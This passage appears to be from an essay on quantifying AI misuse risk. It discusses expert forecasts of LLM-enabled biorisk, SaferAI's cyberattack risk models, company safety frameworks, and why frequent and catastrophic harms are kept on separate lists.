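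Failed attacks can show which steps attackers get wrong. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo and is not known to have killed anyone, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. A model that could have corrected that mistake would have been far more dangerous than one that only suggested anthrax. Evaluators can learn this from a single failure, though one case is almost no help in estimating how often such attacks will happen.

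### Estimates from experts and risk models

Structured surveys of experts are probably the best source for the probability itself. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but fell to 0.4% if safeguards such as screening synthetic DNA orders were also in place.

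Taken literally, the increase in the annual risk of such an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Incident data could not confirm the increase for a long time, because the chance of going 20 years without one is 94% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one. Such a period would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.3.

The experts also misjudged the timing. Most expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but a test by the biosecurity group SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. This is a reason to repeat such surveys often, though it doesn't show that the experts' estimates of the danger were wrong.

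Risk models break the expert's task into smaller judgements. In December 2025 the French organisation SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Experts linked these quantities to AI systems' scores on hacking tests, and a simulation combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

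This is close to the five-step procedure, with expert opinion filling the gaps in the measurements. It lets a critic dispute one number without rejecting the whole conclusion. But errors multiply, so if each of four quantities could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the final estimate could be off by a factor of 16.

AI companies have begun to make such estimates too. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but has only begun to work out how to assess manipulation. The method is therefore less developed for propaganda and deception than for biological attacks, even though propaganda and deception have left many more records.

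### Why keep two lists?

Ranking frequent and catastrophic harms on one list would make the order depend on the least reliable numbers. If a model raised the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. But if the estimated increase were wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could be 100 or 10,000. Better data on fraud or sexual abuse would not settle whether those harms should rank above or below such an attack.

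The two kinds of harm also require safeguards at different times. With voice fraud, a company can release a model, watch for misuse and tighten its safeguards, although some people will be defrauded before it does. With a biological attack, the safeguards have to work before the first attempt. Cyberattacks can cause both kinds of harm, because the same model might help with thousands of small thefts and with one attack on a power grid.

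Even with separate lists, it is still hard to decide how to divide money and staff between them. A company could neglect frequent harms by giving the second list no budget. The present frameworks carry some of this risk because their thresholds commit companies to act on catastrophic misuse, while decisions about impersonation depend on product policies that the companies can change more quietly.

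Google took a small step towards a remedy in April 2026, when it added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, with proportionate safeguards. The levels cover weapons and misaligned AI so far, and Google says it may add other risks. Live impersonation would be a good candidate. A model might reach that level when people without special skills can use it to pose as a particular person on a video call, and succeed much more often or much more cheaply than a similar group using the best existing software.
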